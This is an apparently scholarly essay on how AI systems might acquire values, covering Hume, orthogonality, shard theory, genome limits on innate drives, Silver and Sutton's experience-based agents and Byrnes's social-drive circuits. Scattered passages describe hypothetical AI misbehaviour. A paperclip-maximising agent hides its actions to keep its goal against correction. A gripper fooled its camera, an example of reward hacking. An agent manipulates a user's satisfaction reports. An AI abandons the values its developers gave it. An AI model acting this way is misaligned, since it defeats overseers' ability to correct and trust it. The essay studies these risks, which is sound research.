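David Hume attacked the comparison with geometry in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He complained that nobody who thought morality demonstrable had managed to "advance a single step" in the demonstration, and he doubted that there was anything to demonstrate. He gave the example of an oak that drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that overtops and destroys its parent. Hume argued that the relation between the trees is the same as between a murderer and the parent he kills,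 so if the wrongness lay in the relation, the sapling would be guilty too. But nobody blames the sapling. A realist can reply that the murderer knows what he is doing and chooses it. Hume expected this reply, and answered that a choice is only a different cause of the same relation. His answer is weak because knowing whom one is killing is itself a relation to the victim, and the sapling does not have it.

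Hume's better-known objection is that moral writers move from describing what is to describing what ought to be without explaining the step. "Kicking the dog will hurt it" does not imply "nobody ought to kick the dog" unless we add that people ought not to cause pain. This is the is-ought gap, and its formal counterpart is the proof that behaviour alone does not determine what a person prefers. The gap threatens the premise that reasoning can discover moral truths, at least if the reasoning starts from facts alone.

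Realists can accept the gap and keep the premise. Mathematicians derive arithmetic from axioms rather than observations, and a realist can say that the badness of suffering is also an axiom, one that any clear thinker will accept. But a reasoner can't prove theorems without axioms, so the learner needs either a moral axiom or the ability to recognise one. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that realist theories disagree radically about which moral facts are correct, and that nobody has explained how to tell whether a machine has found those facts or just absorbed a biased sample of human behaviour. The paper takes more seriously Christine Korsgaard's view that people construct moral truths through rational procedures, because that view at least offers a method.

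Hume's other argument is that reason alone cannot move people to act. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he describes a merchant adding up what he owes. The merchant cares about the total only because he wants to pay his debt. People can use reason to learn what causes what, but if they care about neither the cause nor the effect, they will do nothing about it. Hume concludes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Even if moral truths were as eternal as their defenders claimed, he argues, it would be "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it".

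Hume argued that morality moves people, that reason alone cannot, and that morality therefore does not come from reason alone. A realist who wants to keep internalism, the view that moral judgments move people, therefore has to say that reason can move people by itself. She can point to the man who does not care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. Hume would have to say that this man is not being unreasonable, which is hard to believe.

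A realist can also give up internalism and say that moral truths exist whether or not they move anyone. This position is respectable, but it no longer implies that a machine that knows right from wrong will behave well. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* separates moral knowledge from motivation even for human societies, where people would have to converge on the right moral view and also be motivated to promote what is good.

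The obvious repair is to give the learner a desire to do whatever is right and let it find out what that is, like the machine with the sealed envelope. This is probably the most defensible version of the view. The learner works out nearly everything else by reasoning, but it no longer starts without values, because someone has to build in that desire.

### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. On this view, a very intelligent machine's only goal could be to calculate digits of pi or to make as many paperclips as possible. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent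 for long.

Hume's theory of motivation would support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but the thesis does not depend on it. An agent could be moved by moral truth and still have a stronger desire that overrides it. It could also be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths. Bostrom is willing to grant Parfit's claim that a man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays is irrational, because that man could still be brilliant at getting what he wants.

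*The domain of orthogonality* objects that if moral truths are self-motivating, they rule out a large part of Bostrom's range of possible minds. That seems right for minds that fully understand morality. But it doesn't rule out minds that lack this understanding, which could be just as dangerous.

Müller and Cannon add that people who fear a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans in virtually every domain, usually imagine it as intelligent in the way humans are, only more so. But humans can question their goals. Müller and Cannon therefore think it is inconsistent to use this broad intelligence to explain how the machine escapes control, but only skill at planning to explain why it never reconsiders its goal of making paperclips.

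Dung replies that a machine might be able to question its goal but have no motive to change it. A machine that wants paperclips could write the best ethics papers in the world and still keep its goal, because it would see that giving it up would lead to fewer paperclips. People do change their goals, but Dung suggests that either their most basic drives, such as hunger, don't change, or humans and AI systems differ in this respect.

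Dung also has a reply to realists who hold that moral knowledge always motivates. Suppose that a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strict internalists would say that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, because a sincere judgement would have motivated it, but they would not say that such a machine is impossible. If knowing a moral truth requires being motivated by it, then intelligence alone cannot guarantee moral knowledge, and the argument fails at the premise that any capable reasoner will have it. Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, so a machine that is neither could sincerely judge killing to be wrong and still kill.

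Existing systems provide some evidence. Dung points out that developers can use reinforcement learning to make a system excellent at earning almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because this earned points. But these are narrow skills, and a reward is not the same as the goal a network acquires. Dung leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward could produce competence across the whole range of real-world tasks.

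The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suspects that moral sensitivity and general intelligence develop together, so that removing one would damage the other. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. Both claims are about which minds are likely, whereas Bostrom's is about which are possible. If they are right, the realist can at least say that capable machines will usually turn out well, but we would have to establish that by studying machines, since it doesn't follow from realism.

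### Minds that no argument can persuade

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that for any argument, there is some possible mind that rejects it. A mind is a physical system, so if one mind accepts an argument by setting a transistor to +3 volts, an engineer could build a nearly identical mind that sets the transistor to −3 volts instead. He adds that removing all of a mind's assumptions would not make it perfectly open-minded, because what remained could no more reason than a rock can.

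This refutes the view that moral truth must persuade every possible mind, but a moral realist doesn't need that view. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* points out that the same reasoning applies to every subject, since some possible minds reject basic logic and others never learn from experience. For example, a mind might be certain that a monkey filled an urn by picking each ball independently, with a one-in-four chance of red. After drawing three red balls in a row, it would still give the next ball a one-in-four chance of being red. Nobody concludes from the possibility of such minds that mathematics or physics is a matter of opinion.

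One commenter on that post noticed that people use "universally compelling argument" to mean either an argument that would persuade any mind at all or one that would persuade any mind that is sane and intelligent enough. The realist needs only the second kind, but she has to explain what makes a mind sane enough without requiring it to agree with her about morality. In physics there is an independent test, since a mind that never learns from experience will predict badly and fail at most of what it tries. That test doesn't rule out a paperclip maximiser, which could succeed at everything it tries.

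### If Hayy had made other mistakes

Hayy, for example, reasoned well but had no such test. He helped plants and animals because he was imitating the heavenly bodies. If he had kept this rule but held different beliefs about the heavens, equally careful reasoning would have led him to act differently.

| What Hayy believes about the heavenly bodies | What he concludes he should do |
|---|---|
| They are minds that warm and light the things below | Help plants and animals |
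| They are minds that pay no attention to the things below | Leave a deer in its snare |
| They are minds that send drought and disease | Dam streams and make animals sick |
| They are hot gas and rock, without minds | Nothing in particular |

Better astronomy would put Hayy in the last row, where he has no reason either to make animals sick or to help them. This is a problem for the realist, who will say that Hayy was wrong about the facts and that a better astronomer would have put him right. Nor would anything on the island have shown him that a cruel conclusion was mistaken. He gets a stomach ache if he misjudges which fruit is ripe, but if he misjudges his duties, the deer suffer and he notices nothing wrong with his reasoning.

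The realist can better reply that Hayy should never have looked for ethics in the sky, because he could have seen that pain is bad by watching the animals he cut open alive. In the tale, he watched for years without seeing it. The tale is fiction, so it doesn't prove that a real reasoner would have missed it too, but it does show how heavily the realist relies on this kind of direct insight.

### How a reasoning AI might revise human values

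A capable reasoner could also question the values that people had given it. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates one way this could happen with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. A woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone once gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief could still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it.

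According to evolutionary debunking arguments, people have no good reason to trust their values, because natural selection shaped those values and favoured whatever helped people's ancestors to reproduce, whether or not it was morally true. Joyce and Sharon Street apply the argument to morality as a whole, while other philosophers apply it to particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for one's own species.

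Suppose that developers train an AI to prevent suffering and to put humans ahead of other animals. After deployment, it reads about evolution, concludes that the preference for humans is only a product of selection, and drops it. It still aims to prevent suffering, but it may now give the welfare of a farm full of chickens priority over the farmer's. This may or may not be moral progress, but the developers did not intend it. Dale and Saad point out that the argument could have this effect even if it were unsound, because the AI only has to accept it. Developers would find it difficult to hide the argument from the AI because its premises are scattered across so much text. If the AI discovered that they had tried, it might also infer that they hid the argument because it justified a change of values.

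Debunking arguments also threaten the realist's premise that reasoning can discover moral truths, because her axioms rest on intuitions that evolution helped shape. Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments extremely controversial, and some philosophers reject them, arguing that they would also discredit too many other beliefs. An AI trained on human text inherits many human intuitions, which weakens any hope a realist might have that an AI, because it did not evolve, would see moral truths more clearly than people do. Its training also resembles the baobab pill more closely than evolution does, since its developers designed that training to give it particular values.

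## The view that simple rewards and rich experience are enough

Hume thought that reasoning can't move anyone who wants nothing to begin with. But a learner might need only a few crude wants, such as a taste for sugar and a dislike of pain, if experience could turn them into friendship, honesty and concern for strangers. Such a learner has some value content at birth, namely its rewards, but it has no moral principles and no idea of the people it will later care about.

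Quintin Pope and Alex Turner argued in 2022 that human values form in roughly this way, an account they called shard theory. Both work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, proposed in 2025 that AI systems should also learn mainly from their own experience. Pope and Turner mostly want to explain where values come from, while Silver and Sutton want to build agents that are far more capable than people but that people can still steer.

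### How rewards could build values

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. Most of its circuits start out more or less random, it learns to predict what its senses will report next, and it also learns by reinforcement. Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, describes a newborn as having two relevant parts. Genes fix the reward circuits in the subcortex, which lies deep in the brain, while the neocortex, the outer layer that does much of the thinking, begins as an untrained network. Values then develop like this:

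1. A baby flails about and some juice gets into its mouth. The sugar sets off an innate reward.
2. The brain strengthens whatever thoughts and movements came just before the reward, a process called credit assignment. The baby becomes slightly more likely to grab a juice pouch when it sees one.
3. Meanwhile the neocortex is learning to predict the baby's surroundings, so it comes to represent pouches, cupboards and parents.
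4. Later rewards strengthen thoughts that use these concepts. The child can now think about juice it can't see and plan a trip to the kitchen.

A shard is an influence on decisions that forms through rewards in this way and becomes active in certain contexts. When the child considers a plan, each active shard makes the child more or less likely to choose it. The juice-shard favors plans that lead to juice. Neuroscientists describe a similar process in the lamprey, a jawless fish. One region of its brain signals for hunting, another signals for fleeing, and the strongest signal controls the muscles.

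*The Shard Theory of Human Values* illustrates the theory with a social example. A woman sees her friend smile, and her reward centre activates. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to see him or tell him a joke, and makes similar thoughts more likely. In time she develops a "friendship-shard", which inclines her to spend time with him whenever he is nearby.

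This process could lead her to care about something other than the reward. If she had been thinking "he'll enjoy this", the process strengthened a thought about his enjoyment, and she may come to care about it even when she can't see his face. She would then have a new goal, whereas Bostrom's reinforcement learner only gets better at estimating what leads to reward. That would also explain why most people don't want a machine that stimulates their reward centre directly. When she imagines using one, her friendship-shard weighs against it because it does nothing for her friend.

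But the same smiles could have taught her to flatter him, if she had been thinking "this will make him smile". Honest kindness and flattery both produce smiles, just as both of the shorter rules about pain fitted all five lessons. Which one she learns depends on what she happens to be thinking, how her brain generalises, and whether she ever meets a case where kindness and flattery call for different actions.

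The example also doesn't explain why a smile is rewarding. A baby might learn to like smiles because smiling people feed it, or it might like them from birth. In the second case, the baby is born with a small social drive, and the theory must assume more than innate responses to sugar and pain.

Because shards depend on context, the theory predicts that people's values will be patchy. Someone may neglect an old friend for months, then meet him in the street and cancel everything to have dinner with him. People do behave like this, but any account of learning by association predicts the same, so it is weak evidence for shard theory in particular. It is harder to explain people who take up a principle and apply it everywhere, such as someone who becomes a vegetarian after reading one book and stays one at every dinner for forty years. Pope and Turner could reply that earlier rewards had taught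 this person to value consistency. That may be true, but a theory that can explain both patchy and consistent behaviour so easily doesn't predict much.

### What shard theory would mean for AI

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope for the podcast AXRP (2023), described shard theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. If the theory is right, developers would have to find out which rewards and experiences make people kind and give an AI something similar, but they wouldn't have to write down human values.

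An obvious objection is that this amounts to rerunning evolution and hoping for good values. Evolution favoured genes that spread, and people ended up caring about friends and music instead. Another run under similar pressures might produce creatures that reproduced just as well but had values we would hate. In a discussion titled *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe*, Turner answers that neither he nor Pope wants to rerun evolution. They hope to understand how values form in one person and recreate the important part of that process in an AI.

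Critics also point out that children grow up among people who are at least as clever as they are and can usually tell when they cheat. An AI might find it easier to fool its teachers, and each deception that earned a reward would make it more likely to deceive again. In one well-known case, a robot gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. Defenders of shard theory reply that developers control an AI's rewards far more completely than any parent controls a child's. They add that learning from rewards is the only process that has ever produced human values, so anyone who thinks it will fail in AI has to explain what is different. Critics can point to deception as the difference, since controlling an AI's rewards is little help to developers who have been fooled about what to reward.

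### The argument that genes can't refer to learned concepts

Even if crude rewards could produce human values, people might still be born with richer drives. Turner (2022) argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that people are mostly born without such drives, because genes cannot supply them.

He starts with an engineering problem. Suppose engineers want to build an AI that values trees. They expect it to develop a concept of a tree much like ours, so they would like to write a program that looks inside the AI, counts the trees it believes exist and rewards it for each one. But they have to write this program before training, when the AI has no concept of a tree, so they can't know which parts of the network will later encode one, or how.

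Turner thinks evolution faced the same obstacle. People learn what death is, and the concept probably sits in the cortex, which starts out more or less random. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person, so a particular concept is very unlikely to have a predictable location. A person therefore can't inherit a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. Turner concludes that people also can't inherit circuits that detect when they are thinking about their families, considering cheating on a partner, or judging that someone has higher status.

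Genes can use signals that arrive at fixed places. The cells that carry signals out of the retina are in a predictable position, so a person could inherit a circuit that takes their output, detects cute faces and releases a reward. Turner doesn't object to this kind of circuit or deny that genes indirectly influence every adult concept. Engineers also shape everything in a trained network by choosing its design and data, but they still can't predict where it will represent the concept "tree".

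One reply is that concepts might form in predictable places in the brain. Everybody's visual system learns edges first, then shapes, then perhaps people, so an innate circuit could locate the concept of a person at a certain distance from the area for shapes. Turner answers that the brains of people born blind organise themselves very differently, so the circuit would target the wrong place. If the circuit were an important cause of people's concern for others, people born blind would have less of that concern, but they don't.

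This is a good argument against a circuit that depends on location, but it also limits how much Turner's own example can explain. People born blind never see a cute face, so a cute-face detector can't be essential to caring about others either. If innate rewards explain why people care, there must be several that can substitute for one another, perhaps including some for voices, warmth and touch.

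Turner sums up his position as a choice between three possibilities, at least one of which must be true:

1. Engineers can solve the problem of referring to a learner's future concepts, and evolution solved it.
2. Evolution solved it in some way that engineers can't copy.
3. Genes can't refer directly to most of the interesting things that go on in people's minds.

Turner believes the third, and says that either the first or the third would matter enormously for AI alignment. If the first is true, engineers could look for evolution's method and use it. If the third is true, people come to care about one another even though nothing in their genes specifies "other people", so a learner with crude rewards can come to care about people too.

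### Other ways genes might reach a concept

Some of Turner's critics think that an innate circuit could find a concept from examples. Suppose a person inherited a compressed record of ten images of trees. Once the brain had developed, the circuit could find the neurons that respond most strongly to all ten and connect itself to them, wherever they were. The circuit could pick out death in the same way from a few clues. Death tends to follow illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and stops an enemy from doing anything further. These clues wouldn't have to define death precisely, as long as they fit it better than any of the person's other concepts.

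Turner accepts that this is possible in principle, but compares it to the many ideas for aligning AI that sound plausible and then fail when tried. He also thinks that ideas such as unconsciousness and losing one's power to act are no easier for genes to reach than death itself. Others who share his view add that adults often have to explain to children that death is bad and isn't a long sleep, whereas if the fear were innate, children should feel it as soon as they grasped the concept. People can also work out that death is bad from what they already want, since the dead can't have any of it.

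A simpler mechanism would be a circuit that stores whichever face a baby sees most often and makes it rewarding. Turner's side grants that genes could produce this circuit, but rightly denies that it would be locating the concept of family. It would also go wrong in unusual cases such as Hayy's, where it would have attached him to a deer. But most babies see their parents more than anyone else, so the circuit would usually produce love of family without access to the concept. An innate drive can be quite specific in its effects even if it detects something crude, and Turner's argument doesn't rule out such drives.

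Another critic starts from the fact that circuits for fear, hunger and aggression evolved before the cortex. The cortex receives signals from inside the body, such as a racing heart, and learns to predict them. A person who imagines a dangerous armed man may feel afraid because the thought has become linked to the bodily state that would follow. Genes could influence many thoughts in this way without locating any of them. Turner expects that some of this happens, but he doubts that anyone knows it gives genes access to whole categories of thought, which is the question at issue.

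The reaction this objection describes depends mostly on learning, so it is hard to call the objection a refutation. Genes contain nothing about guns, so a person has to learn what a gun is and what it does before the thought of one can frighten her. But the objection does suggest that innate reactions can spread through a person's ideas much further than a taste for juice would.

Turner first gave about a 4% chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of mental event, and raised it to 8% after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He later lowered it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s dispute about instinct. Konrad Lorenz had said that chicks peck innately, and Daniel Lehrman objected that pecking grows out of movements the chick makes inside the egg. It isn't clear why this dispute should count for much. Nobody teaches a chick in its egg, and a behaviour can develop gradually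 and still appear reliably because of the animal's genes. Behaviour geneticists, who find that many human values are partly heritable, also object to shard theory.

### How much the genome can hold

People who think the mind learns nearly everything often point out that the genome is too small to describe a brain. A rough calculation shows the size of the gap.

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four kinds and so carries two bits:

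3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 ≈ 6 × 10⁹ bits, or less than 800 megabytes.

Suppose the cortex has 10¹⁰ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. To say which neuron a connection leads to, one has to pick it out from 10¹⁰ candidates, and that takes log₂(10¹⁰) ≈ 33 bits:

10¹⁴ × 33 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁵ bits.

A full list of the connections would therefore be about 500,000 times too big for the genome. In a news release from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Alexei Koulakov, a researcher there, gives a similar figure for the capacity of the cortex, about 280 terabytes, or 2 × 10¹⁵ bits. Experience could supply the missing information. A thirty-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so if her senses deliver a million bits a second, she has received about 10¹⁵ bits, although much of that is repetition.

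The calculation shows that human genes can't specify the cortex connection by connection. Genes could specify a much simpler nervous system this way. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and around 7,000 connections, and a list of those connections would take up well under a thousandth of its genome.

But the calculation doesn't show that people learn their values. A short rule can produce a large structure, just as a few lines of code can print a billion digits of pi. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. He points out that young animals manage without the enormous numbers of labelled examples that artificial networks need. On his view, the genome contains compressed rules for wiring the brain that are enough to give an animal useful behaviour from the start.

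Zador, Koulakov and two colleagues tested this kind of compression with an algorithm that packs a neural network into a much smaller description, as a genome might, and then unpacks it. According to CSHL, the unpacked network recognised images almost as well as leading AI systems before any training of its own, and it also played the video game *Space Invaders* respectably. In animals, the compressed information would still have to come from natural selection. But the experiment makes it hard to argue that a small genome can hold only simple behaviour.

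Values might not take up much room in the genome. An uncompressed 300-page book on ethics, with 2,000 characters a page, contains about five million bits, less than a thousandth of what the genome holds. Much of the genome has other functions or none, but there would still be space. The main difficulty, as Turner describes, is connecting such a text to a brain that hasn't yet formed the concepts the text is about.

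### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

Pope and Turner leave open which rewards an AI should get, but Silver and Sutton propose an answer in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI systems which imitate people can't go far beyond what people already know, so future agents should learn mostly from the results of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system. It started with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, with a program checking its work.

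Silver and Sutton imagine agents that would learn throughout a long life instead of in short conversations. They would act on the world through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment, and might learn to think in ways that don't resemble human language. They would also learn from "grounded" rewards, which come from the effects of an action rather than from an expert's opinion of it beforehand. A grounded reward for a cake recipe, for example, would come from somebody who had eaten the cake, not from an expert who had only read the recipe.

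Silver and Sutton's argument for simple rewards is strong when it comes to facts. An agent that had learned to reason from human writing 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and no amount of further reading would have corrected it. It would have had to run experiments. Moral mistakes are different, because an experiment exposes them only if the reward already measures the right things. An agent rewarded for profit will soon discover that a product doesn't sell, but not that the factory treats its workers badly, unless this costs money.

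Silver and Sutton list dozens of possible rewards that the world offers, including sales, exam results, energy use, hunger and pain. They mention the hypothesis that maximising even one simple reward in a complex enough environment could produce broad intelligence, because the agent would have to master many skills to do it. That hypothesis is about ability, not values. Silver and Sutton accept that an agent with one fixed reward would be hard to direct towards what its users want, so they propose a reward that changes.

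### How user feedback would adjust the reward

In their sketch, a second neural network calculates the agent's reward. It takes in the user's stated goal and a stream of measurements, and puts out a single number. If the user says "improve my fitness", the number might depend on her heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user also reports from time to time how satisfied she is, and these reports adjust the reward network. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. If R is the reward network, with adjustable weights w, and U is the user's satisfaction, it works on two levels:

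- Lower level: the agent looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward according to R with its current weights w.
- Upper level: the system changes w so that the behaviour the agent then finds produces a higher U.

Suppose the reward starts out as thousands of steps plus hours of sleep, and the agent is choosing between two plans.

| Plan | Daily steps | Hours of sleep | First reward (steps in thousands + sleep) | Revised reward (steps in thousands + 5 × sleep) |
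|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long runs before dawn | 20,000 | 5 | 25 | 45 |
| A walk after lunch | 8,000 | 8 | 16 | 48 |

The agent first recommends the runs. The user tries them for a week and reports that she is exhausted, so the system gives sleep five times as much weight, and the agent switches to the walks. She has corrected the reward without knowing the formula. A few such reports can guide a lot of learning that the agent does by itself.

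Silver and Sutton expect the same process to catch much bigger mistakes. If an agent had the goal of making paperclips, people would show concern long before it used up the Earth's resources, and their concern would change the reward. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise those goals when somebody exploits them. They also hope that an agent would notice when it was causing distress and change its behaviour, which a system that had stopped learning could not do. They concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", that people would have fewer chances to step in when an agent acts by itself for long periods, and that an agent which doesn't think in human terms may be harder to understand.

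For this to work, people have to notice the problem in time, and the agent has to let them change its reward. As Dung's example suggested, an agent that cares about paperclips would want to keep its goal, so it might hide what it is doing. Silver and Sutton could answer that the agent's overall goal is the user's satisfaction, and they do note in a footnote that human feedback may be treated as the single reward behind all the others. But then the agent could also raise U by manipulating the user, for example by persuading her that exhaustion is a sign of progress. Byrnes rejects the plan as inadequate in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).

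The proposal also requires someone to decide whose feedback counts. A user may be delighted with an agent that wins every dispute with her neighbours, but a reward based on her satisfaction reports would leave out the neighbours' distress. Someone could add that distress to the reward, but the agent would not learn from experience that it should count.

Silver and Sutton remark that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that people are part of its experience. The example shows that learning from experience needn't mean learning alone, as Hayy did. It is weaker evidence that a simple starting point is enough, because breeders have selected dogs for friendliness to people for thousands of years.

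### What Silver and Sutton have done since

Silver left the AI laboratory Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026). In April 2026 the London company raised $1.1 billion, Europe's largest seed investment, at a valuation of $5 billion. By September, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026), it had added six "cofounders", three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game *StarCraft II*. The British government also backs the company through its fund Sovereign AI (2026).

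The company's plan is closer to a blank slate than the 2025 proposal was. AlphaProof started from human proofs. By contrast, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describes a "superlearner" that has no pretraining and imitates nobody. It is supposed to discover everything for itself, from basic movements to new science, in "a world built to teach it". With no human text to learn from, it could get its values only from its rewards and the world its builders designed.

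Silver has said a little about how he would keep such a system safe. In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, an April 2026 interview with *WIRED*, he says he wants to place agents in simulations, where they can learn to achieve goals and work together. Researchers could then watch how an agent treats others, including less capable ones. This is a sensible test, since people will be less capable than the agents if he succeeds. Researchers could see bad behaviour before it hurts anybody, although they would still need to know whether the agent behaves the same way outside the simulation.

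Simulations also weaken one of the safety arguments in the 2025 paper. Silver and Sutton suggested that learning from the physical world would slow AI down, because things like drug trials take time, but an agent learning in a simulation doesn't have to wait for physical events.

Sutton presented the paper's ideas in a talk that the Alberta institute Amii published as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). He has since founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be an approximation and the agent must keep learning for as long as it operates. If they are right, Silver's simulations will leave out much that matters.

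Sutton thinks that having a goal is central to having a mind and that all real learning is continual. Continual learning would let an agent correct bad values after its release, as he and Silver hoped, but it could also let good values change. Developers now test a model before release and can expect its weights to stay the same afterward. An agent that never stops learning could pass the same tests and develop different values months later.

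## The view that social drives must be built in

People never stop learning either, yet most of them care about others all their lives. One explanation is that evolution gave humans social drives, which keep rewarding kindness long after the teaching stops. A learner without such drives could have the same parents and lessons and learn a great deal about kindness without wanting to be kind. On this view, experience still contributes much to forming good values, but only in a learner that has the right drives built in.

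Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a similar view in 2008. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has since tried to work out how social drives operate in the brain. He thinks the agents Silver and Sutton want to build would be dangerous without such drives.

### Raising a machine kindly

Yudkowsky's essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* takes its name from a science-fiction plot. A spaceship captain boards an alien vessel that can pass through asteroids. He pries a lever off its bridge and takes it home, and his own ship can then do the same. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery it controlled. Yudkowsky thinks people make the captain's mistake when they propose to produce a kind AI by giving it loving but occasionally strict parents.

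Yudkowsky argues that kind parenting works on a child because the child has inherited machinery that responds to it. Parenting varies much more than the machinery does, so people notice the parenting and overlook the machinery. Biologists have made the same mistake about animals that grow thick fur in the cold, crediting the cold and overlooking the genes. Such an animal needs more genetic machinery than one that always has thick fur, because it also needs a way to sense cold and a link from that sense to its coat. Children also do more than copy what surrounds them. When they grow up hearing a jumble of half-languages, they end up speaking a creole with a proper grammar that nobody taught them. A lizard sent to college, in Yudkowsky's example, would not absorb human culture, because it lacks the machinery to do so.

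The lizard example doesn't settle the matter, because a lizard not only lacks a child's social drives but also can't learn a language or work out what somebody else is thinking. Pope and Turner could say that a child's response to kindness comes from general learning plus a few crude rewards, and that an AI with both would respond in the same way. To rule this out, Yudkowsky would need an example of a learner as clever as a child but without the social drives.

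Byrnes thinks human sociopaths come close to being learners without built-in social drives. They understand other people well but don't care about them, and he says psychologists who try to teach them empathy mostly teach them to fake it. His evidence for this is thin, since it comes from Jon Ronson's popular book *The Psychopath Test*, but sociopaths are still the right comparison.

Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone should want to copy the child's machinery, because it makes children test limits and makes people hate those they feel have cheated them. He thinks it would be easier to program an AI to be nice whatever happens than to program one that becomes nice if its parents are, though he doesn't explain how to do either.

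### A brain in two parts

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024, since revised) divides the brain into two systems. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts in a random state and learns everything within a lifetime. The "Steering Subsystem", mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits specified by the genes. It sends the rewards that shape what the rest of the brain learns to want.

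Pope and Turner's view is similar to Byrnes's, but they disagree with him about how many innate rewards there are and how long learned values last without them. Byrnes believes humans have dozens of innate drives, several of them social. *Social drives 1* (2025) defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good in itself, such as world peace or a nap. He thinks a desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward. If he is right, the woman who learned to care about her friend's enjoyment would slowly stop caring in situations where it brought her nothing, unless some innate drive kept rewarding her for it.

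### How a circuit could reward concern for others

Byrnes agrees with Turner that genes can't know where the cortex will store the concept of another person. His solution is to let the brainstem train other circuits to recognise it. In a woman who sees a friend in trouble, this would work as follows:

1. Innate circuits detect rough signs of another human, such as a face, a voice, a way of walking or a touch. Any of these switches on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. (A conspecific is a member of the same species.)
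2. A small learning circuit watches the cortex and learns which patterns of activity occur when the flag is on. After enough practice, those patterns can switch it on by themselves, so it also comes on when she only thinks about somebody.
3. Another small circuit learns from her own feelings. Each time she is distressed, it gets better at recognising the cortical activity that goes with distress.
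4. When she notices her friend, the flag makes her brain ignore her own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. The cortex fills the gap with whatever feeling it associates with him. He looks miserable, so the circuit that recognises distress fires, although she is fine.
5. The Steering Subsystem now receives "distress" while the flag is on. This combination means that somebody else is suffering, and it triggers a negative reward.

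The genes supply a crude detector, which trains a learning circuit to find a concept wherever it is represented, so the genes don't have to locate the concept themselves. This also answers Turner's point about people born blind, since voices and touch can train the circuit as well as faces can.

Byrnes adds a safeguard to his theory because the learning circuits could easily pick up the wrong patterns. Suppose a woman is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs across the floor. If her brain linked its alarm to whatever she was thinking about, she would learn to fear Taylor Swift. So the brainstem first draws her attention to the spider, and the circuits learn only from what she sees while attending to it.

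The same mechanism could explain why compassion doesn't wear off. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being offering him a button that would vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. Nobody would find out, and he would never meet the aliens, but he still wouldn't press it, because the thought of their suffering is immediately unpleasant. An ordinary learner would discover that harm to distant strangers has no consequences for it, and its compassion would fade. Byrnes proposes that the human circuit stops updating when no person is present, so it keeps applying what it learned from real encounters and doesn't learn that absent people are unimportant.

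### The same circuit can reward cruelty

The circuit doesn't always reward kindness. Byrnes gives it a setting that marks the other person as friend or enemy, and a measure of arousal that tracks how much the encounter seems to matter. A simplified version is

reward = s × a × f,

where f is how the other person seems to feel, from −1 for misery to +1 for delight, a is arousal, and s is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. If a friend is fairly miserable (f = −0.8) and a is 1, the reward is −0.8. If the friend is also the woman's boss and a rises to 2, it is −1.6. If he is an enemy and a is 1, it is +0.8, and she enjoys his misery.

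It also matters whether the other person is thinking about her. People tend to notice somebody most sharply when he turns and looks at them, and at that moment he usually has them in mind. So the circuit often ends up rewarding his pleasure in her, and not only his pleasure. Byrnes gives the four results these names:

| | He isn't thinking about her | He is thinking about her |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: she wants him to be happy | Approval: she wants him to like and admire her |
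| Enemy | Schadenfreude: she wants him to suffer | Provocation: she wants to pick a fight |

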